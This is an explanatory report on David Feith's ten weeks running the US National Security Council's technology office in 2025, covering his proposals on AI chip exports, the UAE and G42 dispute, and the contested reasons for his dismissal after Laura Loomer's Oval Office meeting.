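# David Feith at the National Security Council in 2025: his technology role, his dismissal and AI chip export policy

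## Who is David Feith, and what job was he given in January 2025?

David Feith, a former journalist and State Department official, ran the technology office of the US National Security Council (NSC) for the first ten weeks of Donald Trump's second term. The NSC is the White House body that coordinates foreign, defence and security policy among government departments. Fortune (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House fired Feith and several colleagues in early April 2025, shortly after the activist Laura Loomer met Trump in the Oval Office. The case drew attention because Loomer held no government post and Feith had been pressing for tighter limits on foreign sales of AI chips while the new administration was still deciding its policy on them.

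### Career before 2025

Feith came to technology policy through his work on China. He edited opinion articles for The Wall Street Journal in New York from 2010 to 2013, then wrote editorials on Asian politics and economics from Hong Kong until 2017, according to *David Feith*, a profile by the Hudson Institute, the Washington think tank that hired him after his time at the NSC.

Feith spent Trump's first term at the State Department. Until 2019, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's speaker biography, *David Feith*, he served on the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house strategy group, where he advised on China and the wider region. He then became deputy assistant secretary for East Asian and Pacific affairs, overseeing two offices whose work included South China Sea policy, security cooperation and foreign aid. He also regularly represented the department in meetings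 with other agencies, so by 2025 he knew the process he was about to help run, though only as a State Department representative.

Little of this was chip policy. What he brought was a view of China. The Wire China, in *David Feith on Trump 1.0 vs. Trump 2.0 and China* (2026), credited him with an important part in the first administration's turn to a harder line on Beijing, and noted how much weight he put on ideology. In February 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, named him an adjunct senior fellow in its new Indo-Pacific programme. His articles from the Biden years run in the same vein. Jewish Insider, in *Trump's National Security Council staffs up*, picked out a 2021 warning about Israel's growing ties to China, and another piece that treated Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the first battle of a new Cold War. (Jewish Insider also placed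 him at the Pentagon in Trump's first term. His own biographies list only the State Department for those years, though they do mention consulting for the US Air Force.)

Feith's father, Douglas Feith, was under secretary of defense for policy from 2001 to 2005, and Jewish Insider counted him among the neoconservatives of the George W. Bush era. This bears on how Trump's supporters saw David Feith, because Loomer and her allies use "neocon" as a hostile word for Republicans they think too ready to intervene abroad.

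### The appointment

Politico reported on Monday 13 January, a week before the inauguration, that Feith would oversee national security and technology issues. A source confirmed to Jewish Insider that he was joining the NSC, but the transition team did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. His full title was special assistant to the president and senior director for technology and national security. A senior director heads one office within the NSC.

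The post did not require a Senate vote. The NSC does not publish an organisation chart, and freedom-of-information law does not cover White House files, as the Institute for Global Affairs notes in *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council* (2025). This secrecy is a large part of why accounts of Feith's ten weeks in the job rely so heavily on anonymous officials.

Feith's new boss was Mike Waltz, a Florida congressman whom Trump had picked to lead the NSC staff as national security adviser. Waltz hired mostly from Capitol Hill. Walker Barrett, a House Armed Services Committee aide, handled defence. Thomas Boodry, from Waltz's own office, handled relations with Congress and would lose his job in the same purge as Feith. Eric Trager came from the Senate to run the Middle East office. Others, including Ivan Kanapathy, who handled Asia, had served in Trump's first term. CBS News, in *Trump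 tapping several who served in first administration for National Security Council*, also listed Alex Wong as deputy national security adviser and Sebastian Gorka as counterterrorism director.

One person familiar with the hiring told Jewish Insider that the new team looked less experienced than its 2017 predecessors, and that other agencies might end up driving policy as a result. A second source thought experience mattered less: "What matters most is having authority to convene." Convening is a large part of a senior director's job.

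### How a senior director shapes policy

On 20 January Trump set four levels of meeting in a White House memorandum, *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). The lowest level is the Policy Coordination Committees, where assistant secretaries from the departments meet under a chair from the NSC staff. The chair is normally a senior director, as Julia Curlee explains in *The Purge* (2026). Curlee was acting senior director for intelligence programs and lost that job the night Loomer visited the Oval Office. The next levels are the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-in-commands, and the Principals Committee of cabinet members, which Waltz chaired. The president chairs the highest level, the council itself.

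Suppose the question is whether a Gulf state may buy 100,000 AI chips. The technology committee gathers the departments' views and drafts options. The deputies check that the analysis is ready for a decision. The principals can then decide, but only if every voting member backs the same option or abstains, and none of them thinks the president has to decide. Otherwise the question goes to Trump.

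A senior director has no vote among the principals and signs no regulations, but has influence earlier, while the options are being prepared. Under the memorandum, the committee's chair invites the departments in consultation with the NSC's executive secretary, and can set up working groups with the executive secretary's agreement. NSC staff may also write options that no department has proposed. Much of the debate over which choices are reasonable is finished before a cabinet secretary reads the paper. After the president decides, the same committee monitors whether the departments carry out the decision.

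Under the memorandum, NSC staff must fairly present the options and the principals' disagreements. Curlee traces this "honest broker" model to reforms after the Iran-contra scandal of the 1980s. Feith arrived with a settled view of China, so he had to take part in the argument while also, at least on paper, presenting all sides of it fairly.

The memorandum also left the Commerce Department, which is in charge of chip exports, without an automatic seat, which was odd for a council with a technology office. Trump did not list the commerce secretary among the council's members or the deputy commerce secretary among the regular attendees of the Deputies Committee, though Waltz and Wong could invite them.

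The Commerce Department held the legal power over export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods or technology may go abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, describes the licensing process. An exporter applies to BIS, which screens the application against its watch lists. The departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approval, denial or return without action. If they disagree, the case moves up through a dispute process, after which BIS records the decision.

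The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to an export licence. Officials from the reviewing departments told the Government Accountability Office that BIS had sometimes removed conditions the departments had agreed on, without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. In either case, BIS writes the final terms. A plan from Feith's office could take legal effect only if Commerce turned it into a regulation or a licensing decision.

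### The NSC he joined

The job was powerful on paper, but the NSC structure around it began to break down within two days of the memorandum.

On 22 January Waltz's chief of staff, Brian McCormack, summoned about 160 NSC staff to a conference call. They were detailees, career specialists on loan from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI and other agencies, usually for one or two years. McCormack told them to go home and come in only if the leadership contacted them, according to a recording described in *Trump staff sends 160 national security aides home*, an Associated Press report in Fortune. Waltz wanted a staff fully aligned with the president's agenda, and a spokesman called the review entirely appropriate. According to Curlee, the White House told the 160 to clear their desks. The recording supports the milder wording, but the practical difference was small, since some of the staff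 lost their White House email soon after the call and the Associated Press thought they were unlikely to get any substantive work during the review.

New people were already arriving from agencies whose expertise the administration valued, so not all the offices were empty. But Curlee says it takes 12 to 18 months to learn such a job. Neither account breaks the 160 down by office, so it is unclear how many people Feith's own directorate lost.

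Restrictions on interagency meetings may have mattered more than the size of the staff. Curlee writes that the new senior directors for China, the Middle East and Russia tried to restart these meetings in the first few weeks, but that the White House chief of staff had them suspended and they could resume only with the personal approval of Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. Curlee was in the building at the time, but is a single source and a critic whom the administration had removed, and does not mention the technology office by name. The Institute for Global Affairs had drawn the opposite conclusion from early signs, but it relied on a law firm's forecast that more decisions might now fall to assistant secretaries.

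If Curlee is right, the power to convene mattered much less in early 2025 than the memorandum suggests. A senior director who wanted to move policy would have been in a weaker position, dependent on Waltz's personal backing and on direct dealings with officials at Commerce and elsewhere.

### The chip rules he inherited

AI chips are advanced processors, mostly designed by Nvidia, that do the calculations for training and running AI models. Large models need thousands of them working together in data centres, so how fast the chips exchange data matters as well as how fast each one computes.

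The first Trump administration had controlled semiconductor technology mainly by company. It put Huawei and other Chinese firms on BIS's Entity List, which requires exporters to seek a licence before supplying them. The Biden administration moved to controls on the chips themselves, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022 BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later BIS restricted those too, with rules based on a chip's total processing performance and performance density.

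Nvidia's next response included the H20, an H100 with fewer processing cores. This makes it much less useful for training, but Nvidia kept its memory fast and tuned it for inference, which means running a finished model. When Feith took up his post, Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence.

Biden officials also feared that Chinese institutions were renting computing power from foreign data centres, or building their own through shell companies, as Sam Winter-Levy explained in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). So from 2023 they required licences to export advanced chips to several more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Emirati AI company G42 got its Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as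 a partner. Officials did not want to repeat such negotiations with each country.

Their substitute was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration released on 13 January 2025, the day Politico reported Feith's appointment. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | The United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Essentially unrestricted |
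| Two | Most of the world, including India and the UAE | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed a technology-security arrangement with Washington |
| Three | Adversaries, including China, Russia and North Korea | BIS would presume against granting a licence |

Several exceptions loosened the caps. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's total, according to the Biden White House's summary, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company from a tier two country that met the security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, outside the national cap. Big American cloud companies could build in most countries under a single approval if they kept at least half their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent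 in any one tier two country. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, but did not restrict openly published models.

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Their better argument, as Winter-Levy reported it, was that countries facing American quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden officials replied that China could not meet its own demand for AI chips and had shown no capacity to export many. Republicans disagreed about the rule. Some attacked it, but Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised its approach, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to go ahead.

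The timing left the new administration to settle that argument. The rule took effect on publication, 15 January, but BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. Trump's officials therefore had until mid-May to keep, rewrite or drop it. On 13 May, after Feith's dismissal, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule.

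## What did Feith argue for on AI chips and China?

Feith wanted the US government to withhold the best American AI chips from foreign buyers, at least for a time, so that they would not be used for China's benefit. The main account of what he proposed in office, a September 2025 New York Times investigation reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes website, describes the plan in only a few sentences. Feith explained his thinking at much greater length in 2026, but by then he was a think-tank fellow commenting on decisions that the administration mostly made after he left.

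### The "America First" AI chips plan

In early 2025, several administration officials, including NSC staff, wanted tighter export rules, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. The Times names Feith as one of them. He pushed what he and his colleagues called the "America First" AI chips plan, which would have restricted foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year.

The paper published little more about the plan. Its reporters interviewed more than 75 people, many of them anonymously, and read correspondence, but they did not say who described the plan to them. It is unclear whether "restrict" meant a ban, a cap or a stricter licence review, whether an American cloud company could still have put the newest chips in its own data centres abroad, and how far the plan got. It may have been a draft among a few colleagues, or the Deputies Committee may already have had it.

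If the plan covered all foreign buyers, it was stricter on close allies than the AI Diffusion Rule, which left them almost unrestricted. The Times does not explain why Feith's group chose a year. One guess is that the group based it on Nvidia's release schedule. The company brings out a new generation of chips roughly every year, so a one-year delay would have kept foreign data centres about one generation behind American ones.

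### Why the UAE was the test case

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. He came to Washington in March 2025 seeking an export policy that would give the UAE more of the most advanced American chips, the opposite of Feith's plan. The Times lists Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the visitors to the Emiratis' compound by the Potomac. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined by video. On 18 March Trump hosted the sheikh for dinner at the White House, with the vice-president and much of the cabinet.

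Three days later the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. US government sources called this a direct result of the meeting, according to Adamson's *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (2025), but the terms were vague and it was unclear whether the UAE would get more chips in return.

Four days before the inauguration, a company Tahnoon controlled reportedly agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Representative Ro Khanna described the deal in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), citing a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Khanna did not suggest that Feith had known about it.

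American officials had been arguing about G42 for years by then. Tahnoon had also asked the Biden administration for chips, and once met Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on his yacht. Biden's national security staff and some intelligence officials had serious doubts because the UAE had exercised with the Chinese military and G42 had partnerships with a range of Chinese technology companies. They worried that China could use the computing power in Emirati data centres to develop weapons without importing any chips. Alan Estevez, then an under secretary of commerce, recalled telling the sheikh that he would have to "make a choice".

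The result was the April 2024 deal in which G42 agreed to break with its Chinese partners and work with Microsoft instead. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, and G42 reportedly removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centres. G42 got only a small number of advanced chips, with rules on how it could use them.

Critics doubted that the break was complete. Adamson cites a Bloomberg report of July 2024 that G42 had quietly moved its Chinese investments to Lunate, another fund that Tahnoon oversees. In February 2025, a month before the sheikh's visit, 140 senior Emirati officials travelled to China to discuss investment, including in new technologies. Representatives of Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund and minority shareholder in G42, went with them. Adamson read this as hedging between the United States and China. The trip is weaker evidence about chips, because China is the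 UAE's largest trading partner and a trade delegation doesn't show what happens inside a data centre. G42 told the Times that it was committed to safeguards and audits.

Other officials besides Feith had doubts about the UAE. Landon Heid, Trump's nominee for a senior post at BIS, had narrated a House committee video about G42's Chinese connections, according to *Trump's Rush to Cut AI Deals in Saudi Arabia, UAE Opens Rift*, a May 2025 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Middle East Eye, citing one source whom the NSC had briefed, reported that the council tried to play down the UAE stop on Trump's Gulf tour that month, partly because of Emirati ties to Beijing.

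G42's plans were also so large that a one-year hold on the best chips would have had little effect if it had exempted the company. Its chief executive talked of an "intelligence grid" running on 300 to 500 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, when AI data centres worldwide used about 21 gigawatts. Each gigawatt needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Other measures of early 2025

When Trump fired Feith, the Financial Times' *Donald Trump fires national security officials after activist alleges 'disloyalty'* called him a China hawk who "would have played an instrumental role" in measures against Beijing, including export controls. The newspaper gave this as its own judgement, without citing anyone. It was describing what the job would have allowed him to do, and did not credit him with any control already in force.

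The administration was busy with export controls during Feith's ten weeks at the NSC, but his part in that work is unclear. On 20 January Trump ordered a review of the whole export control system to close "loopholes". A month later, *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) described early discussions that closely fit Feith's views. Some officials wanted to restrict the chips that Nvidia made for China, and others wanted to lower the Diffusion Rule's licence-free limit of about 1,700 chips. A former Biden official said the outgoing team had passed several unfinished ideas to Trump's NSC, including a block on American technology for the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT, and had found the new staff receptive. Such ideas would probably have gone to the technology office, but the article does not name Feith or anyone else who worked there.

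On 25 March BIS added more Chinese companies to the Entity List. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) attributes this to the administration in general. Feith may well have been involved, since his office coordinated this kind of policy, but no one has reported that he was.

Feith has linked only one measure to his own time in office, and it concerns investment. "We published the American First investment policy in February 2025," he told The Wire China in January 2026, in an interview that the Hudson Institute republished as *Trump 1.0 vs Trump 2.0 and China* (2026). "We" could mean his office or the whole administration, so the remark does not show that he wrote the policy. In the White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), Trump promised to ease limits on foreign investors in sensitive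 American businesses "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries. He also promised a fast track for investors from allied countries who avoided partnerships with those adversaries. Officials who distrusted G42 similarly wanted access to chips to depend on a provable break with Beijing. But the memorandum does not cover chip exports, and Feith said that even on investment it had led to little action.

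BIS, which any chip plan depended on, was also disrupted. For about two weeks, it stopped processing licence applications filed after 5 February, The Korea Times' *Trump's US government shake-up hits agency enforcing export controls aimed at China* (2025) reported. The administration dismissed Matthew Borman, who had worked on chip controls under both Trump and Biden, and forced out Eileen Albanese, who had run semiconductor licensing. The Diffusion Rule had not changed by 7 April, according to The National (2025).

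Feith has since told The Wire China that in Trump's first term, officials across the government drew up tough proposals on China and the president chose among them. In the second term, he said, the team has mostly pursued what Trump specifically asks for. If so, a plan that came from the NSC staff was at a disadvantage from the start.

### His reasoning, in his own later words

Feith's fullest statement on chips is his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026, *AI and the American Dream*. He did not mention the "America First" plan there or in the interview, but both show the beliefs behind it, assuming these had not changed much in a year.

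Feith began with computing power. He told the senators that China has good engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but is short of advanced chips, and that the advantage in AI increasingly goes to whoever has the most. Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still trailed the H100, which Nvidia had launched in 2022. The difference in quantity was even larger. Feith cited the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimated that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the United States' total of about 6.9 million.

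Feith therefore sees chips as Washington's best source of leverage over China and thinks it should not sell that advantage away. He also thinks broad controls work better than narrowly targeted ones. In the interview he conceded that existing controls were "a lot more like Swiss cheese than would have been ideal". He said the most effective was the near-total block on selling China the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, while the least effective were those that barred sales to one Chinese factory but allowed them to another across the street. This preference may help explain why he would back a general hold on the best chips over country-by-country bargaining.

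Feith said Chinese companies were renting chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or even Ashburn, Virginia, a practice that had already worried Biden's officials. He called this remote access and complained that the government had known about the gap for years without closing it. (In November 2026 the administration issued new rules restricting remote access.) He also pointed to smuggling, citing an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was about 660,000, or a third of all China's computing power.

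Feith argued that the Trump administration opened a third gap when it dropped the Diffusion Rule. Biden's officials had folded older limits on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into that rule. When Trump's officials stopped enforcing it without a replacement, Feith argued, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, although their parent companies in China could not. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disputed that any such gap had existed. By then, BIS had confirmed that these sales need a licence.

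Feith did not defend the Diffusion Rule, and said the administration had "some good reasons" to stop enforcing it. He also wanted America to "export confidently to allies and trusted partners", and backed a bill that would speed up such sales. These positions are hard to reconcile with a year-long restriction on foreign access. The plan may have had exemptions that the Times did not report, or he may have seen it as a pause while the government worked out whom to trust. He did not tell the senators whether he counted the UAE as a trusted partner.

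### The case for selling widely

The best-known opponent of this view inside the administration was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser. There is no record of the two men debating it. Feith had already left by late April, when, according to the Times, Sacks began making his case in meetings. The White House says Sacks joined the chip talks only in May.

Sacks believed the United States would win by having American chips run the world's data centres. He told colleagues that sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited, with suitable safeguards. In his view, Gulf states would spend their money on AI anyway, and the choice was whether they became "the piggy bank for American A.I. or for Chinese A.I." If Washington refused them, they would turn to Huawei, which Sacks believed was catching up. He said in Riyadh that to check for chips leaking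 to China, one could simply "send someone to a data center and count the server racks".

He also claimed the "America First" label. According to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, Sacks pointed out that the Emiratis would have to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and that American cloud companies would own and run most of the computing power in the UAE.

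Supporters of wide sales also point to lost revenue. Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in a year, compared with more than $61 billion in the United States. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* attributes the gap largely to export controls. Huang argues that Nvidia could have reinvested the revenue from lost sales in research and jobs. Feith answered in his testimony that chips are only one part of the AI business, and that more chips for China would help Chinese companies train better models and build cloud services to sell abroad, in competition with American ones.

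Like people such as Feith, Sacks said in July 2025 that the United States should not sell China its best chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He disagreed with them mainly over sales to third countries and over how much access China should have to older or weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this depends on whether China could have supplied the Gulf if America had refused. Feith's production figures are the best evidence that it could not. A data centre can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but only if enough can be made, and at 1 or 2 percent of American output Huawei would struggle to supply even China. According to NDTV, the officials who opposed Sacks in May 2025 concluded that with so large a lead, Washington could insist on firm security promises before it sold anything. Sacks's argument is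 stronger over a longer period, because estimates for 2026 don't establish what Huawei will be able to export in 2030, or how hard it will be to win back a country that has built its systems around Chinese hardware.

The rivals also disagreed about whether anyone could police the chips after delivery. Counting racks would reveal a missing server, but not a Chinese customer renting one that was still in place. The draft UAE agreement barred Chinese AI companies from remote access but left the details to a later working group. One weakness in Feith's case is that his evidence of leakage comes mostly from Southeast Asia, and he gave the Senate no example from the UAE. Also, if Chinese companies can rent chips in Virginia, limits on exports to Abu Dhabi deal with only part of the problem. Rules about who may rent computing power would cover more of it.

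Feith also addressed whether export controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. The Center on Global Energy Policy thinks they may have encouraged the development of Huawei's Ascend chips. Feith replied that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so its drive for self-sufficiency must have other causes. His examples show that China did not need controls to seek self-sufficiency, but controls could still have had an effect, and nobody can observe how quickly Huawei would have developed without them.

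## How was he dismissed, and what reasons were given?

Feith lost his job on 2 or 3 April 2025, about two weeks after Trump's dinner with Sheikh Tahnoon. The White House did not say why it removed him in particular. Press explanations come from Loomer, a few remarks by Trump, and anonymous officials who contradict one another.

### The weeks before

Waltz was already in trouble for accidentally adding Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief of The Atlantic, to a group chat in March. Waltz had set up the chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and senior officials used it to discuss upcoming strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Trump considered firing Waltz but did not want to give his critics the satisfaction.

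Loomer, meanwhile, was attacking administration officials on X. *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns* (Lee, Madhani and Miller, 2025) cites a person who said she had complained to friendly officials about being left out of the vetting of NSC staff, and thought Waltz relied too much on "neocons". Her attacks could be effective. In late March she called Adam Schleifer, a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, a "Trump hater" who should be fired, and the administration fired him within two hours.

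Loomer's public targets at the NSC included Alex Wong, Waltz's deputy, and Ivan Kanapathy, who handled Asia. Haberman, Swan and Bensinger, in *Trump fires 6 NSC officials after Oval Office meeting with Laura Loomer*, name several officials she had gone after in those weeks, but not Feith. If she had a case against him by then, she seems to have kept it private.

### The meeting of 2 April

Loomer met Trump in the Oval Office for about 30 minutes on Wednesday 2 April, shortly before Trump announced new tariffs in the Rose Garden. She sat across the desk from him with a sheaf of papers attacking the character and loyalty of NSC officials. Her list had roughly a dozen names, according to *White House fires multiple administration officials after president meets with far-right activist*, a CNN report by Lillis, Treene and colleagues.

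Vice-President JD Vance attended, as did Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; Sergio Gor, who ran the Presidential Personnel Office; and Steven Cheung, the communications director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended part of the meeting. Scott Perry, a Republican congressman, had come with his own list of complaints about staff, and his appointment overlapped with Loomer's.

Accounts differ on when Waltz arrived. Haberman and colleagues, who spoke to eight people, write that he joined late, while Lillis and colleagues write that he was already in the room on other business when Loomer arrived. Waltz briefly defended some of his staff, without success, but neither report says whether Feith was one of them. AlterNet's *'Toxic force'*, summarising another New York Times story, says that Trump ended the presentation by telling Waltz "I want all of them fired" and hugged Loomer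 as she left. This is a second-hand version of an anonymous account, but it fits what the eight sources described.

### Who lost their jobs

Lee and colleagues reported that Gor's office carried out the firings after the meeting. CNN said the firings happened on Wednesday, while others said Thursday, the day Axios broke the news.

Reporters soon named four dismissed officials. Besides Feith and Thomas Boodry, they were Brian Walsh and Maggie Dougherty. Walsh was the senior director for intelligence and had been a senior aide to Marco Rubio on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Dougherty handled international organisations and had once worked for Nikki Haley, who ran against Trump for the 2024 Republican nomination. Her whole team was also dismissed, according to two sources cited in Jewish Insider's *Top NSC staffers forced out after Trump meeting with Laura Loomer*.

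The total is less clear, and the reports did not all count the same thing. The Hill's *National Security Council staffers fired in wake of Trump meeting*, updated early on Thursday afternoon, reported that three senior officials and at least two junior ones were fired. CNN counted at least four people. Haberman and colleagues counted six, and CBS News' *Trump National Security Council staffers purged, U.S. officials say* reported at least six, with more expected. KSL's *White House national security officials fired, sources say, in Trump's first purge*, a Reuters report, also counted at least six, but included people the White House had reassigned. Several officials on loan had returned to their home agencies over the weekend before Loomer's visit, so including reassignments could easily raise the number.

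The figure of ten comes from one Axios source, who said "possibly as many as 10". Dougherty's team might account for some of the difference between six and ten, but nobody reported how large the team was. Six is the best-supported figure. The Times still used it in September 2025, in the investigation that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted, and by then it counted Feith among the six. Its first story had named only Walsh, Dougherty and Boodry.

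Late on Thursday the administration also fired General Timothy Haugh, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and his deputy. The NSA is the country's electronic intelligence agency and is separate from the NSC, so these two firings do not belong in the count of six. According to DW, the White House and the Pentagon gave no reason for firing Haugh, and Loomer appeared to take credit for it the next day.

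### Curlee's account

In her July 2026 article, Curlee treats the dismissals as one purge. She lists the people dismissed as herself, the NSA director, and the senior directors for technology, the Middle East and legislative affairs. She leaves out Dougherty and refers to Walsh only indirectly, as the Republican staffer who led the intelligence directorate.

The Middle East director is hard to explain, because none of the press lists from that week includes one. Curlee may have treated two rounds of firings as one. Her own article says the May purge removed the top officials for Iran and Israel, and that a new Middle East director had been in the job for only 12 days when the United States struck Iran in June.

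The article also gives 2 April as the date of Curlee's own removal. That was her last day, but she had known for several days that she was leaving, she said in Wittes, Curlee and Patja's *Trans and Indispensable in the Trump White House* (2026), a podcast transcript. Her boss phoned at the weekend to say that her White House tour was over, but didn't know why. Friends then sent her a post about a transgender Biden "holdover" in the intelligence directorate. Loomer had published such a post on the Saturday, according to Haberman and colleagues. The White House still asked Curlee to come in on Monday, and she finished a budget item and handed over her work before leaving on Wednesday.

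Curlee's case supports the account of two Reuters sources, who said that some dismissals came before Loomer met Trump. It is weaker evidence about Feith, because Curlee was a career officer on loan from the CIA, while Feith was a political appointee of this administration, and no report puts his dismissal before the meeting.

### Trump's explanation

Trump did not need a reason to dismiss Feith. A White House spokeswoman said in August 2026, in response to Curlee's criticism, that the president can remove any executive branch official at his discretion, Nawaz and Vela reported in *Ousted transgender CIA officer warns White House politics undermining U.S. intelligence*.

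On Air Force One on Thursday, Trump told reporters that "we're always going to let go of people", meaning people he didn't like, people who couldn't do the job and people who "may have loyalties to someone else". He did not say which of these reasons applied to Feith. He called Loomer "a very good patriot" and said she had recommended people for jobs, but denied that she had anything to do with the firings.

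Trump's denial is hard to believe. One of CNN's sources called the firings a direct result of the meeting, and on Thursday night Loomer wrote on X about "the NSC officials I reported to President Trump". The best support for the denial is a CBS News source's statement that conversations about the staff had begun before Loomer arrived, but the same source said that her material made their firing certain.

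### Loomer's explanation

Loomer is the only named person to have given a reason for opposing Feith specifically. She told the Times that she opposed him partly because of the political views of his father, Douglas Feith, when he served under George W. Bush, and that the chip negotiations had nothing to do with it. Douglas Feith was in charge of Pentagon policy when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and many of Trump's supporters blame neoconservatives for that war.

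Loomer's explanation is believable as a partial one, because she often held people's relatives against them. She questioned Wong's loyalty because his wife had worked at the Justice Department under Obama and Biden, and she called two federal judges compromised because of what their adult children did. Feith's family may still seem a thin reason to want him fired, since his own government career had been entirely under Trump. Her phrase "in part" also allows for other reasons, and the Times published her explanation five months after the firing, in an article about whether the UAE had gained from it. By then she had an obvious interest in denying any link to chips.

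### "Neocons"

One source told Axios that the firings were "being labeled as an anti-neocon move", and a US official told it that Loomer was furious that neocons had "slipped through" the vetting. Two Reuters sources also thought the aim was to remove officials whose views were too interventionist for Trump's allies. His father's name and his own hawkish articles made Feith an easy target for such a campaign.

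This explanation fits the group as a whole less well. Wong and Kanapathy were more prominent targets than Feith, and both kept their jobs that week. Trump's allies also used "neocon" loosely, applying it even to Goldberg, a magazine editor. A source told Jewish Insider that the firings might not be directly about foreign policy views, and that Loomer had compiled examples of past opposition to Trump. For Dougherty, the example was her work for Haley. The outlet did not report what Loomer had compiled on Feith.

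### Vetting and Waltz's weakness

Three sources in the Reuters report on KSL said that several of those fired had heard there were problems with their background vetting. Another source mentioned concern about leaks to the press. The vetting explanation looks doubtful because CNN reported that all four named officials had passed the administration's own checks in the previous few months, including questions about their loyalty to Trump's agenda. Gor had run those checks, and his office was now firing people it had helped to approve. Perhaps someone had found new information, or the problem was with a security check rather than the loyalty questions, but no one has said so.

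Jewish Insider's source linked the dismissals to vetting in a different way, saying that Waltz had angered Wiles and Gor by trying to get his NSC staff past the personnel office's checks, and that the office had rejected some of his choices. On this account, his staff were dismissed because of a quarrel between Waltz and the people who controlled hiring. That would explain the dismissal of Boodry, who came from Waltz's congressional office. It is also consistent with CNN's account, since Waltz could have tried to avoid the checks and failed. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, and the quarrel does not explain why Feith was dismissed while other Waltz appointees stayed.

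The Signal affair probably mattered because it left Waltz unable to protect anyone. The same source said the affair had used up his remaining political capital. CBS News' source said it "opened the door" to a wider review, in which the White House looked at whom NSC staff had been meeting and reprimanded some for meeting the wrong people. Neither source said Feith had taken part in the chat or been reprimanded. Waltz kept his job until 1 May.

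### Was it about chips?

No source shows that chip policy was a motive for firing Feith. The suspicion that it was rests on timing and on who benefited. Feith's "America First" chips plan stood in the way of what Tahnoon had come to Washington to get. On 31 March, two days before Loomer's meeting, the White House counsel signed an ethics waiver that let David Sacks take part in decisions that might affect his own investments. Lutnick, who had visited the Emiratis in March, was in the Oval Office for part of Loomer's presentation.

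No account of the meeting mentions chips. The Times wrote that the firing "turned the tide for the U.A.E.", but this describes the effect of the firing, not the reason for it. The newspaper called Loomer's intervention unexpected and did not report that Sacks, Lutnick or anyone connected with the UAE had asked her to target Feith.

The other firings also make a chip motive less likely. Reuters noted that the officials' portfolios had little overlap, and Boodry's work with Congress and Dougherty's on international organisations had no obvious connection to Emirati data centres. Someone who wanted Feith gone because of chips could have added his name to a purge that was happening for other reasons, but there is no evidence that anyone did. Feith also had sensitive work besides chips. Kayla Tausche, a CNN correspondent, said on PBS that he had been helping with the negotiations over TikTok and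 its Chinese owner, ByteDance.

Feith does not appear to have spoken publicly about why he lost the job. CBS News asked him for comment that week and published no reply.

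## Did his removal change export-control policy?

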